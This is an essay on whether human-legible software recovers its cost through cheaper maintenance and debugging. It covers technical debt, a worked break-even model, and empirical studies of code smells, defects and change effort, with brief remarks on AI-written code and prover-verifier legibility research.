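# Does human-legible software pay for itself through cheaper maintenance and debugging?

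## What legibility means in software, and why it is said to cost something

Programmers spend most of their working time changing existing programs to correct faults, add features or adapt to new laws or machines. To change code safely, they first have to work out what it does. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (Oliveira, Santos and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that developers spend between 58% and 70% of their time on this. Writing code that the next reader can understand quickly also takes time. Software engineers have long argued over whether that time is recovered later through cheaper maintenance and debugging, and the question matters more now that AI systems write code.

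Take a company that charges interest on late invoices. A programmer could write the rule like this, in the language Python:

```python
def f(a, d):
    return a * (1 + 0.015 * max(0, (d - 14) // 30))
```

or like this:

```python
GRACE_DAYS = 14
MONTHLY_RATE = 0.015

def amount_due(invoice_total, days_overdue):
    # Contract, clause 7: simple interest, none for part of a month.
    chargeable_days = max(0, days_overdue - GRACE_DAYS)
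    full_months = chargeable_days // 30
    return invoice_total * (1 + MONTHLY_RATE * full_months)
```

Both functions give the same result for every invoice. A maintainer who has only the terse one can work out the arithmetic in a minute or so: subtract 14, divide by 30, drop the remainder (which is what `//` does), and charge 1.5% for each unit left. But they can't tell what the 14 stands for, or whether the original programmer dropped the remainder on purpose. It looks like a mistake, so a newcomer might try to fix it. A maintainer who has the longer version learns that 14 days is a grace period and that the contract forbids charging for part of a month, so the rounding has to stay. If the company extends the grace period to 21 days, they edit one named line. In the terse program, they would have to search for every 14 and decide which ones are grace periods.

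Neither version shows which other parts of the system use the result, or what would break if it changed. To find out, a maintainer needs tests, a sensible division of the program into parts, or a colleague who remembers the dependencies.

### Legibility and its neighbours

For maintenance, legibility means how easily a competent person can work out what a system does, why it does it, and what a change to it would do. Researchers often use the word more narrowly. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues, 2021) reserves "legibility" for visual features such as indentation and line breaks, and uses "readability" for the effects of structure and naming. The 2024 study adds "understandability", which covers both as well as documentation and is closest to the broad sense. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (2023) collects differing definitions from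 several authors, one of whom includes ease of testing and modifying in "comprehensibility".

The 2021 review, which covers 54 studies comparing ways of writing the same code, also suggests which parts of the broad definition researchers have tested. In 83.3% of the studies, researchers checked whether people got something right, such as predicting a program's output, and in 55.6% they asked for opinions. They seldom had anyone extend or rework a program. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how quickly people understand a few lines of code than of whether they can foresee the effects of a change, and a maintainer's expensive mistakes come from failing to foresee those effects.

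Legibility also depends on who is reading. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (2020) quotes an older definition under which code is understandable to the extent that its purpose is clear "to the inspector", and inspectors disagree. Oliveira and colleagues describe one open-source project in which a reviewer asked for an `if` statement to become a ternary expression, a compact one-line form of the same choice, and another in which a reviewer asked for the reverse. Both wanted the code to be easier to understand. Experiments have not settled which form is easier to understand. In one, people misread the compact form, but in a similar one the researchers found no such effect.

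Legibility doesn't guarantee correctness, and an illegible program may run correctly for decades. If the contract called for compound interest, both invoice functions would undercharge, though someone checking the code against the contract would spot the error sooner in the longer function.

Legibility is also different from both simplicity and its opposite, spelling everything out. The terse function has fewer parts and is harder to maintain, but sometimes bare arithmetic is easier to understand than a descriptive name. In August 2025 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, refused a batch of proposed changes that had come late and included a small "helper" function, `make_u32_from_two_u16`, for joining two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number. Torvalds replied on *RISC-V Patches for the 6.17 Merge Window* (2025) that the helper made any code that used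 it incomprehensible. A longer extract in *I think Torvalds would vibe with Zig*, a thread on a programming forum, gives the reason. A reader can see from `(a << 16) + b` that `a` moves sixteen binary places to the left and so becomes the upper half, but has to look up `make_u32_from_two_u16(a, b)` to find out which number goes there.

Documentation, such as the comment about clause 7, is one way to make a program legible. But if the company renegotiates the contract and nobody updates the comment, it will mislead readers, and the program will be less legible even though it has as much documentation as before.

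Legibility serves the broader goal of maintainability, which is how cheaply and safely people can correct, extend and adapt a system. It does not guarantee maintainability, since a perfectly clear program can still be slow to change if every test run takes two days.

### What it costs

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, AI safety researcher Jan Leike divides the drawbacks of making AI systems behave as intended into worse performance, extra development effort and later deployment. The same categories apply to the drawbacks of making software legible.

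Most of the cost is development effort. Somebody has to think of the names, split the calculation into steps and find the clause in the contract, and somebody else has to review the result. Oliveira and colleagues classified 2,401 comments that reviewers had attached to particular lines of code in open-source Java projects, and found that just over 42% asked for something easier to understand. That share depends partly on the researchers' judgement. When they looked more closely at 385 of these comments, reviewers had given understandability as their reason in only 50, and the researchers inferred it for the other 335. Programmers accepted 83.9% of the suggestions in that sample and later reversed only two, which suggests they agreed, although they may also have gone along to get their changes approved. Four popular automatic style checkers could catch less than 30% of the problems, so most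 of this work falls to people. Documentation adds recurring work, because someone has to revise the text whenever the code changes.

Review also delays release, and a refusal like Torvalds' delays it further. A refusal can make the program slower too, when a team rejects a fast design because nobody could understand it well enough to maintain it. Accounts of legibility's drawbacks seldom include this loss of speed.

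AI researchers have measured a loss of this kind, and the phrase "legibility tax" comes from their field. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. It got about 60% of them right, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, instead trained one model only to get the answer right and a second to rewrite the first one's solution in checkable form. The solver scored 57.0% on their test and the rewritten solutions scored 56.9%, so making the work legible afterwards barely reduced accuracy in this small experiment. Their own version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, scored 22.3%, though they acknowledge that this may be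 partly because their model did not reason before writing its proof. They ran no trials with human readers.

Such experiments can show only the downside of legibility, because a solution to a school mathematics problem has done its job once somebody has checked it. People go on changing software for years, and earlier work on legibility might save effort with each change. For software, the legibility tax therefore has to mean the cost of keeping a system legible minus whatever legibility saves, which is negative if the savings are larger.

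### Cunningham's debt

Programmers, too, have long written first and tidied later, and the most influential account of the dangers is Ward Cunningham's. Cunningham's 1992 report to a programming conference described WyCash, a large program for managing investment portfolios. It introduced the debt metaphor, according to Cunningham's own list, *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. The report compares releasing a first version of some code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds development, provided that the programmers soon repay it with a rewrite. Too much immature code "will make a program unmasterable", as programmers retreat into narrow specialities and the product finally becomes inflexible. Untidy code worried Cunningham because it led to people losing control of the program.

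Cunningham explains the metaphor more explicitly in *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, the transcript of a later video. His team kept learning how to think about the financial objects in their program. Wherever the code still reflected an older way of thinking, the mismatch would keep slowing them down, and the lost time was the interest. If a team adds features for years without ever reorganizing the code, the program ends up "simply does not contain any understanding", in his words, and all the team's effort goes to interest. Cunningham says programmers should write code that reflects their current understanding as clearly as possible, even when that understanding is partial, because otherwise they won't be able to tell later what they had been thinking. He rejects the popular reading of debt as writing code badly now with a promise to do better later. In his account, even careful teams accumulate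 debt, because their understanding changes as they learn.

Technical debt now usually has its popular meaning, which is any shortcut in a system that makes later work on it more expensive, whether or not the programmers knew better at the time. Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* (2019) gives the standard example. Adding a feature to a confusingly organized program takes six days, when it would take four in a clear one. The two extra days are interest, the additional cost of working while the shortcut remains. The principal is the cost of removing the shortcut, here five days to clean up the organization. Whether to clean up depends on how much similar work is coming. Fowler notes that the metaphor is imperfect, because interest on a loan builds up with time. Bad code costs nothing to keep if nobody needs to touch it, since the interest is due only when somebody has to work on it.

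Programmers repay principal mainly by refactoring, or restructuring code without changing what it does, for example by renaming `f` to `amount_due` throughout a program. They often decide where to start by looking for code smells, patterns such as a very long function or a meaningless name that they take as signs of poor design, though a smell does not prove that the code will cost anyone money.

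Fowler (2019), in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, argues that high internal quality saves more than it costs. Internal quality here means how well a program is organized inside, where users never see it. A programmer adding a feature to a well-divided system of 500,000 lines can find the few hundred that matter and ignore the rest. In a tangled system they must read far more, and they make more mistakes, which someone then has to find and fix. Fowler grants that the good version takes extra effort at first, but the skilled developers Fowler consulted believed that poor code slows them down within weeks, so the extra effort would soon come back. Fowler presents this as the opinion of experienced developers and adds that nobody has a sound way to measure either a team's output or the internal quality of its code.

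### Why the question is pressing now

For most of the history of programming, some understanding of the code took no extra work, because whoever wrote a function had usually understood it at least once. This is no longer true at some of the leading AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions that September, and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" its work. Anthropic does not define a contribution, so the figure could refer to lines or to whole changes, but the rise was fast on any definition. *Anthropic admite* (iMasters, 2026) reports that Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production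 systems rose from single digits in February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

The more relevant figure for legibility may be the volume of code. In the third quarter of 2026, the average amount of code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level, but no engineer reads 45 times faster. A company in this position can slow down until its people understand all the code, or it can let the share that anyone understands shrink. Understanding the code has become a separate expense, which a company can decide to stop paying. Anthropic does not propose to do this with its most advanced models. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as not expecting to be able to let Claude build successive generations of them safely without meaningful human supervision or understanding. That argument is about safety and leaves open whether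 understanding ordinary software saves money.

The claim that it does comes in three versions, which need different evidence:

1. Some legibility pays. Over a system's lifetime, at least part of the effort that people put into making it understandable saves more than it costs. Hardly anyone would deny this outright, since a company that named all its functions `f` would soon regret it. The open questions are how large the saving is and which systems live long enough, and change often enough, to collect it.
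2. Most organizations buy too little legibility. This is a claim about the next hour of effort, and that hour could be wasted even where the earlier hours paid handsomely. Its defenders also have to explain why companies that watch their costs would leave the money lying there.
3. Legibility pays even when machines do the maintenance. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and tests code over many steps with little human input. If such agents work as well with `f` as with `amount_due`, the saving in human reading time disappears, and legibility has to earn its keep by letting people check the work or take it over. If agents trip over the same things that people do, clear code would still save money, this time on the agents' computing bill and on their mistakes.

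## How to calculate whether legibility pays over a system's lifetime

Legibility is an investment. A team spends extra hours now and hopes to save more than that later. The saving in any one year is:

```
yearly benefit =
    changes per year × (hours saved per change × wage
                        + defects avoided per change × cost per defect)
  + reduction in the yearly chance of serious failure × its damage
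```

The hours saved are the interest in Fowler's version of the debt metaphor. The defect term is included because people who misunderstand code tend to break it. The last term applies even to code that nobody is changing, since that code can still fail, and engineers who don't understand it may take longer to repair it.

A saving five years away is worth less than the same saving this year, because the code may be out of use by then and the money could have earned a return elsewhere. If a fraction `s` of code survives each year and the discount rate is `r`, the saving in year `t` has a weight of `(s / (1 + r))^t`. These weights add up to `s / (1 + r − s)`. If the yearly saving is constant, legibility pays when that saving multiplied by the total weight exceeds the extra cost.

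### A worked example

In this invented example, a team spends 80 extra hours making a billing module legible, and every later change to it takes 4 fewer hours. The module has an 80% chance of surviving each year, and the company discounts future savings at 10% a year. An hour saved in the first year therefore counts as 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.73 hours, an hour saved in the second year counts as 0.53, and the weights for all years add up to about 2.67. One change a year is worth 4 × 2.67, or 10.7 hours, over the module's life, so the team needs 7.5 changes a year to recover its 80 hours.

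At 12 changes a year, the team saves 128 hours, so the legibility tax is −48 hours, a net saving. At five changes a year, it saves 53 hours and the tax is +27 hours, a net loss. The wage doesn't affect either result because the extra work and the savings are both measured in hours.

Halving or doubling one input at a time moves the break-even point as follows:

| Input | Value in the example | Changes needed per year if it halves | Changes needed per year if it doubles |
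|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hours spent | 80 | 3.75 | 15 |
| Hours saved per change | 4 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Yearly chance that the code goes out of use | 20% | 4.4 | 16.7 |
| Discount rate | 10% | 6.3 | 10 |

The discount rate affects the result least. Misjudging how long the code will last skews the result about as much as misjudging the hours.

The example leaves out upkeep, defects and disasters. If the team also spends 10 hours a year keeping comments and documents correct, it needs 10 changes a year to break even instead of 7.5. Leaving upkeep aside, if legibility prevents one 20-hour defect in every 20 changes, it saves an average of one more hour per change, and the break-even point falls from 7.5 changes a year to 6.

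Avoiding serious failures can be worth more than all the other savings from legibility. Suppose legibility cuts the yearly chance of a million-dollar failure from 1% to 0.5%. That saves an expected $5,000 a year, or 50 hours of work at $100 an hour, which repays the investment even if nobody ever changes the module. But a failure this rare happens once a century or less on average, so no company could confirm the drop from its own records, and anyone can get the answer they want by choosing the size of the drop.

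### What the evidence says about the inputs

Arguments for legibility often start from maintenance's share of a system's cost. Minkiewicz's *Lessons Learned from the ISBSG Maintenance & Support Dataset* gives the usual belief as 65% to 85% of the total cost of ownership, but adds that very few studies have looked at the subject. *Maintenance of Department of Defense Mission Critical and Mission Support Software*, by Bailey, Baker and colleagues (1997), found reports that put the US military's yearly bill anywhere from $700 million to $20 billion, depending on what people counted as maintenance. Much of what people call maintenance is new work. *Determining the Distribution of Maintenance Categories*, by Schach, Jin and colleagues, compares records from three products with a 1978 survey in which improvements took 60.3% of the effort and corrections only 17.4%.

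Derek Jones, who collects data on software engineering, thinks people overestimate maintenance's share of software costs. In *Average maintenance/development cost ratio is less than one* (2017), Jones combines cost and lifetime data for IBM mainframe software and estimates that the average application costs 0.81 times as much to maintain as to build, which would make maintenance about 45% of the total. Most applications are retired early, after little maintenance, while a few stay in use for a long time and cost a great deal to maintain. About 79% of the applications in maintenance at any moment will cost more to maintain than they did to build, so people who look only at current applications get an inflated figure. Jones assumes that maintenance costs the same every year, and concedes that this is the estimate's weak point.

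Jones worked out an earlier break-even rule in *Break even ratios for development investment decisions* (2012). If a team adds some percentage to its development cost to make a system maintainable, maintenance costs have to fall by at least twice that percentage, so spending 10% more on development has to cut maintenance costs by at least 20%. This rule is stricter than the worked example in one respect, because it assumes that the team keeps paying the extra percentage during maintenance. If only 60% of systems survive each year, Jones puts the required reduction at six times the added percentage, though the full formula gives less than five.

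Data on how programmers spend their time is the best evidence of how many hours legibility could save on a single change, which a share of total cost doesn't show. For *Measuring Program Comprehension*, Xia, Bao and colleagues recorded 3,148 working hours of computer activity by 78 professionals at two Chinese outsourcing companies over two weeks. The professionals spent about 58% of that time understanding programs, 24% navigating between files and pages, and 5% editing code.

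On those figures, a ten-hour change includes about six hours of working things out. Legibility would have to cut that time by more than two thirds to save four hours, compared with about a third on a 20-hour change. So the four-hour saving in my example is generous for small changes.

Better code also wouldn't save some of that time. Xia and colleagues examined 200 sessions in which somebody had spent more than 20 minutes understanding something. They blamed missing or inadequate comments in 46% of the sessions and meaningless names in 38%, but they also blamed time spent searching the web in 42%. A session could have several causes. They did not examine short sessions for comparison, so the percentages don't show how much time better comments and names would save.

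Estimates of how long code lasts depend on whether a changed line counts as dead. *Software evolution* (Spinellis et al., 2021) followed individual lines in 89 long-lived open-source projects and found that, in the median project, half were deleted or changed within 2.4 years. But legibility saves money when someone changes code, so this calculation should count a changed line as alive. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) followed lines through moves and rewrites in 120 projects and found that half were deleted within 3.0 years, which corresponds to about 79% surviving each year. Counting moved and rewritten lines as dead would have cut the 3.0 years to 1.3 and raised the example's break-even point to more than 17 changes a year.

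Neither study counts a line as dead when its owners abandon the whole project, which happens often. Jones estimates in *Half-life of software as a service, services* (2018) that half of Google's software services close within about 4.1 years, compared with roughly seven for 1990s mainframe software. *Half-life of Open source research software projects* (2025) gives half-lives from just over two years for code written for a single publication to around six for shared infrastructure. If the company in the example also has a one-in-ten chance each year of scrapping the entire system, it needs almost 11 changes a year to break even. Projects vary so much that averages are a poor substitute for a company's own records. Gurov estimates that fast-removing projects delete lines at 12.5 times the rate of slow-removing ones.

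Changes are also unevenly spread within a system. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Monstrous* (2024), in most open-source projects 20% of the methods (named blocks of code like `amount_due`) account for over 80% of change by size, although the concentration is weaker when counting revisions. Suppose a system has ten files that would each take 80 hours to make legible, and programmers make 100 changes a year, 80 of them in just two files. Treating all ten files takes 800 hours and saves about 1,067. Treating only the two busy files takes 160 hours and saves 853. Treating the other eight therefore takes 427 hours more than it saves, even though the project as a whole saves time.

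Teams can partly predict which code will change. Given two new lines from the same project, Gurov's models correctly predicted which one developers would revise sooner about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were little better than chance at predicting which lines would be deleted, because teams usually delete code by dropping a whole file or feature.

### Fowler's payback within weeks

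In *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, Fowler claims that teams recover the time they spend on good internal quality within weeks. He bases this on a sketch of two curves, each showing the total features a team has delivered over time. The careless team starts ahead because it skips the tidying, but each new feature takes it longer to add than the last, and the careful team overtakes it. The estimate of when the curves cross comes from developers' opinions, not measurements.

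In the worked example, the team recovers its 80 hours after 20 changes, ignoring discounting. Five programmers who each change the same module once a week reach that point in four weeks. If the module gets 12 changes a year, it takes 20 months. Fowler's timing is therefore plausible for code under heavy development but much less plausible for other code.

The formula can also leave out revenue from the extra features that tidy code gives a company time to add. In Fowler's essay, two rivals sell the same flight-delay app, and the one with tidy code adds features every week until it has taken the other's customers. An hour saved in that case is worth what the extra features earn, which may be far more than a programmer's wage.

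Some evidence beyond experience supports Fowler. In 2024 he added a reference to *Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022), which found that work took more than twice as long in files with poor scores on CodeHealth, a commercial measure based on code smells. The study compared existing files and did not measure what the better ones had cost to write. The studies of code survival also support him, since they show that changes come early, when savings count most. Gurov found that programmers revised 28.6% of lines within a year. However, Spinellis and colleagues found that in 81 of their 89 projects, lines changed or removed by their own author were typically younger than lines changed by somebody else. Many early changes therefore come from the code's own author, who least needs it explained.

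### When debt is the right choice

Fowler sorts technical debt into four kinds, by whether a team took it on knowingly and whether doing so was sensible. Debt is deliberate and prudent if a team weighs the cost of cleaning up and then ships a rough version to meet a deadline. It is deliberate and reckless if the team just declares that it has no time for design. It is inadvertent and reckless if the programmers take it on without noticing because they don't know what good design looks like. It is inadvertent and prudent if the team makes good decisions but understands only afterwards how it should have built the system, as happened to one team in Fowler's essay.

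Prototypes are the clearest case for deliberate debt. In a comment on Jones's *Learning useful stuff from the projects chapter of my book* (2020), Allan Kelly, who writes about software development, raised the possibility of ignoring future maintainability and working on it only if the system survives. Suppose a prototype has a one-in-four chance of surviving, and making it legible takes 80 hours now or 160 later, when its author has forgotten the details. Waiting means 40 hours of work on average. That is less than doing the work now until the chance of survival reaches one half, or somewhat less if people will be changing the code in the meantime. This calculation assumes that somebody does the work later. In their book on software engineering, Google's engineers similarly accept deferring maintenance as long as the choice is explicit and its deferred cost is clear.

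Most software can be short-lived even though some lasts for decades. At the 88% yearly survival that Jones estimated from 95 Japanese systems, about 8% would still be running after 20 years. Sherwood (2018), in *Development vs maintenance*, answered Jones with the examples of Linux and of old mainframe systems still in critical use, but these are consistent with Jones's estimate. The survivors also aren't a random sample. Kelly argues in *Most software dies young* that successful software lives because people use it, and that software in use keeps changing. So once a prototype has won its first customers, the average survival rate is too pessimistic, and the case for waiting weakens quickly.

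Code that nobody will change, such as a one-time script for moving a company's records to a new database, needs little legibility unless a mistake in it could do serious damage. But code that has gone unchanged for years may still need changing. Spinellis and colleagues suggest that some old lines survive because developers are afraid to touch them. A company that counts only past changes would conclude that such code isn't worth clarifying, and its programmers would keep working around it.

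## Whether readable code has fewer defects and is faster to change

The break-even calculation needs estimates of how many hours legibility saves on each change and how many defects it prevents. In laboratory experiments, programmers read two versions of the same short program, so any consistent difference in their speed or accuracy comes from how the code is written. But real changes can take days and involve many files, so other researchers compare good and bad files in the records of working projects. The bad files also tend to be longer, which makes it hard to separate the effect of code quality from the effect of length.

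### Experiments on reading code

Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, asked 88 Java developers to find mistakes in 27-line programs. One program was meant to turn names like `text_in_notation` into `textInNotation`, but a faulty line made the first letter of each later word lower-case instead of capitalizing it. Some developers saw a function named `camelcase` that wrongly used `lowercase`. Others saw the same code with the functions named `convertUnderScoreToCamelCase` and `lowercaseFirstLetter`. With the longer names, developers found mistakes of this kind about 14% faster and went back and forth through the code less.

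The names made no difference when the mistake was a missing bracket or semicolon, which people can spot without understanding the program. This suggests that good names save time by helping people understand the code. Only experienced programmers benefited. The 14% may understate the benefit of good names, because even the short names were real words such as `parts` and `result`, and earlier experiments had found single letters worse than words. But the developers knew that each program contained exactly one mistake, which made the task much easier than ordinary debugging.

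In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) measured errors instead of speed. Atoms of confusion are small, legal code patterns that people tend to misread. For example, `a = b++;` copies the value of `b` into `a` and then adds 1 to `b`. The clearer version, `a = b; b += 1;`, does this in two steps. When 132 computer science students predicted what short programs would print, they were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make mistakes with seven of the 14 patterns tested than with the clearer versions. (The top figure must be a ratio of odds, unless fewer than 2% of students got the clearer version wrong.) The experiment repeated in Java an earlier study of C by Gopstein and colleagues. Gopstein's team later found that the 15 patterns they had confirmed as confusing appear about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects.

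The link to bugs in finished software is much weaker. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026) cites an analysis in which bug fixes were only 1.25 times more likely than other changes to remove such patterns. Programmers presumably catch many misreadings in testing and code review before release. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites studies that also link the patterns to bug-prone code in Java projects. In a survey it cites, most programmers recognized certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite working code.

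### Tornhill and Borg's 39 codebases

The most striking figures from real projects come from Tornhill and Borg, who examined 30,737 files in 39 companies' private codebases, using six to twelve months of records for each. The code was in 14 languages, mainly C++. All the companies used CodeScene, a tool that checks each file for code smells, such as duplicated code or a function that does far too much, and combines them into a CodeHealth score from 10 (best) to 1 (worst). Files that score 8 or more are classed as "healthy", those below 4 as "alert", and the rest as "warning". CodeScene's staff set these boundaries using examples they had scored by hand.

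To estimate development time, the researchers combined the log of saved changes, or commits, with records from the task tracker Jira. For example, if a developer marks a task as in progress at 9:00, commits changes to files A and B at 11:00, and commits another change to A at 15:00, the method assigns six hours to A and two to B. It counts the full time before a commit toward every file in that commit, even if the developer spent 1 hour 55 minutes on A and five minutes on B. This probably understates the difference in development time between good and bad files, since they often share a commit.

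| Class | Files | Average defects per file | Average hours per task | Average hours for a file's longest task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 27,352 | 0.25 | 130 | 252 |
| Warning | 3,035 | 0.94 | 232 | 567 |
| Alert | 350 | 3.70 | 292 | 2,166 |

Files in the worst class had 15 times as many defects as healthy ones, and tasks involving them took 124% longer. Their longest tasks took almost nine times as long, which would make deadlines harder to predict. The reported times are almost certainly elapsed time, including nights and weekends, because 2,166 hours of work would fill more than a year of 40-hour weeks.

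The worst class contains only 350 files, or 1.1% of the total. By my calculation from the averages, those files contained about 12% of all the defects, so a company that removed every defect from them would still have most of its bugs. Healthy files contained about 62% of the defects because there were so many of them.

The figures also don't prove that poor code causes defects. A file with many defects gets many hurried repairs, which introduce code smells. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials to settle the question.

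Tornhill and Borg also have a commercial interest in the result. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024) discloses that Tornhill founded CodeScene and is the main developer of CodeHealth, and that Borg leads the company's research. CodeScene's customers supplied the code, and the researchers keep their reasons for choosing those customers confidential. They published anonymized data, so outsiders can check the analysis but not the choice of codebases.

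### Very good code and unfamiliar code

Borg, Pruvost and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing, not Diminishing*, combined these data with 40 more codebases, for a total of 46,211 files, and asked whether improvements matter more at some scores than at others. Average defects fell as scores rose from 1 to 5, stayed level up to 8 and then fell again. Average development time fell steadily from a score of 4 upwards. They combined both results in a simple model of how much useful work a team gets done, in which the benefit of each extra point rises steeply above 8. If this is right, companies that stop improving their code once it is good enough are missing the largest gains, which would support the claim that most organizations invest too little in legibility.

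I don't think the study supports that much. The model leaves out the cost of raising a score, so it shows increasing benefits, not increasing returns on investment. The researchers also fitted a cubic curve, and a falling cubic that levels off in the middle must steepen again afterwards. Most files are at the top of the scale, so the data do constrain the curve there, but at least half of all files scored a perfect 10. Very short files have little room for code smells, so the files that scored 10 may have few defects because they contain little code.

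CodeHealth also predicted poorly for individual files, explaining 3.8% of the variation in defects and 0.6% of the variation in time. Tornhill and Borg earlier reported a correlation of −0.58 between score and time, which would correspond to about a third of the variation. With a fit this weak, a manager can't use a file's score to predict how long the next task in it will take. The averages for good and bad files could still differ greatly, particularly when so few files are bad.

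Familiarity with a file might explain some of the remaining variation. *U Owns the Code That Changes* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023) studied developers in the 40 codebases who had made less than a tenth of the past changes to the file they were working on. Small changes took these developers 45% longer in the worst code than in healthy code. Large changes took 93% longer in the worst code than in the middle category, the only significant difference for large changes. Both effects are small compared with the ordinary spread in times.

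The researchers conclude that poor code slows developers who don't know it more than those who do. This is plausible, because someone who knows a file well can rely on memory when the code is unclear. But they didn't test the comparison directly, and the time taken to make changes also differed between good and bad code for developers who had made over 90% of a file's changes. They show more clearly that most changes to poor code come from people who have seldom worked on it. Either nobody wants to take over such files, or files without a regular maintainer deteriorate.

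### How file length can produce the same figures

All these comparisons count defects per file, and long files have more places for defects. Suppose code quality has no effect on defects, and programmers introduce an average of two in every 1,000 lines. A healthy file of 125 lines would then have 0.25 defects on average, and a file of 1,850 lines in the worst class would have 3.70, which are exactly Tornhill and Borg's averages.

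If the files in the worst class averaged 925 lines instead, they would have four defects per 1,000 lines, or twice the healthy rate. At 500 lines they would have 3.7 times the healthy rate. The true figure could be any of these, because the data contain no file lengths. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 follow-up, and strongly believe that including length would explain more of the variation. Tornhill and Borg found a correlation of only 0.13 between the number of lines added to a file and development time, but that number doesn't measure how long the file already was.

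This objection applies less to the time figures because they are averages per task, so a file doesn't get a higher figure merely because more tasks involve it. But the hardest tasks may tend to involve a system's long, central files, and those tasks would take longer even if the files were well written.

### Six programmers and four versions of one system

In *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues had an unusual opportunity to separate the effect of code smells from that of code length. Four companies had each built the same web-based system, mainly in Java, from one specification, and all four versions had been in use for two years. When the platform changed, the researchers hired six professional programmers from the Czech Republic and Poland to adapt the systems and add a user-requested feature. Each programmer did three such tasks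 on one version and then repeated them on another. An editor plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file, which is far more precise than estimating it from the time between commits.

The researchers looked for 12 code smells and used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to effort while holding others constant. At first, five smells went with more effort. The clearest cases were Feature Envy, where a function mostly uses data from elsewhere in the program, and God Class, where one unit of the program does far too many jobs. But files with a smell were on average twice as long as files without one. Once the researchers controlled for file length, only Feature Envy still went with significantly more effort, and only just. When they also controlled for the number of changes to each file, no smell did. Refused Bequest, where one part of a program inherits features it doesn't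 use, went with less effort.

The second control, for the number of changes, is questionable because it could hide some of the effort that smells cause. The programmers had to commit their work at least once a day, so a file that took several days to change collected more changes. A confusing file may also need more attempts. But this doesn't alter the result for most of the smells, because controlling for length alone had already removed nearly all the significant links.

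A bigger problem is the study's size. The four systems contained only 11 God Classes, and controlling for length halved their estimated effect but left it positive, with a wide margin of error. The study therefore doesn't show that God Classes are harmless. It also tested each smell separately, and smells may do more harm together. In an earlier experiment that Sjøberg and colleagues describe, 24 students and professionals answered questions about open-source code. A God Class or an overgrown function made no difference by itself, but code with both took longer to understand and led to more wrong answers. The four systems were also undergoing their first major changes since going live, so the study can't show the effects of ten years of such changes.

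Soh, Yamashita and colleagues used the same recordings in *Do Code Smells Impact the Effort of Different Maintenance Programming Activities?* and divided the programmers' time by activity. Smells affected editing and moving between files more than file length did, but file length mattered more for reading and searching. The size of the change mattered more than either for every activity. The reading result weakens the case for using smells as a measure of legibility, because illegible code should add the most time to reading.

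### Is length a rival explanation or part of legibility?

Programmers treat length as a large part of maintainability. In *Ghost Echoes Revealed*, Borg and colleagues used 304 Java files, each rated at least three times by experienced developers. CodeHealth matched the majority view on maintainability for 93% of the files. A rule that rejected every file over 275 lines matched it for 91%, and the two methods did equally well overall across other cut-offs. So a study that controls for length may remove much of what people mean by hard-to-maintain code.

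But some files are long because they do a lot. If a programmer splits a file of 1,850 lines and 3.70 defects into ten files of 185 lines, the average falls to 0.37 defects per file, but the system has as many defects as before. When defects come from how much the system does, length is a rival explanation to legibility. Length is part of legibility only if clearer organization lets people do the same job with less code or safely ignore most of the code. Even then, fewer lines aren't always better, as the terse invoice function shows.

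Researchers need systems that do the same job to tell these cases apart, and Sjøberg's four versions are the best example here. The times below are averages for all three tasks, adjusted because programmers were faster the second time.

| Version | Files | Total lines | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 107 | 15,943 | 24 |
| B | 161 | 30,429 | 39 |
| C | 58 | 10,440 | 17 |
| D | 127 | 11,303 | 28 |

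Version B had almost three times as much code as version C and took more than twice as long to change. Versions C and D had about the same amount of code, but D took 11 hours longer to change even though its files were half as long. The comparison covers only four systems, so many other differences could explain these results. Still, they suggest that companies gain more from writing less code for the same features than from dividing it into smaller files.

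### Evidence from SonarQube

Another way to deal with length is to count changes and faults per line. Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019) did this for 33 open-source Java projects in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*. SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool, checks code against several hundred rules without running it. They took snapshots of each project every six months and compared classes, the main building blocks of a Java program, that broke at least one rule with classes that broke none.

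The study found almost no difference between classes that broke a rule and classes that didn't. When one class was picked at random from each group, the one that broke a rule had more changes per line only about six percentage points more often than the other did. For faults, the gap was half a percentage point. Even for classes with 17 or more violations, the gap was 13 points for changes and under four for faults.

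The result for faults is less conclusive than it looks because at least three quarters of the classes had no recorded faults, so most comparisons were ties. If 1% of clean classes and 1.5% of the others had a fault, the gap would be only half a percentage point, but the others would be 50% more likely to have one. The result for changes is limited because people may change a class often to meet business needs, so frequent changes don't necessarily mean that each one was expensive.

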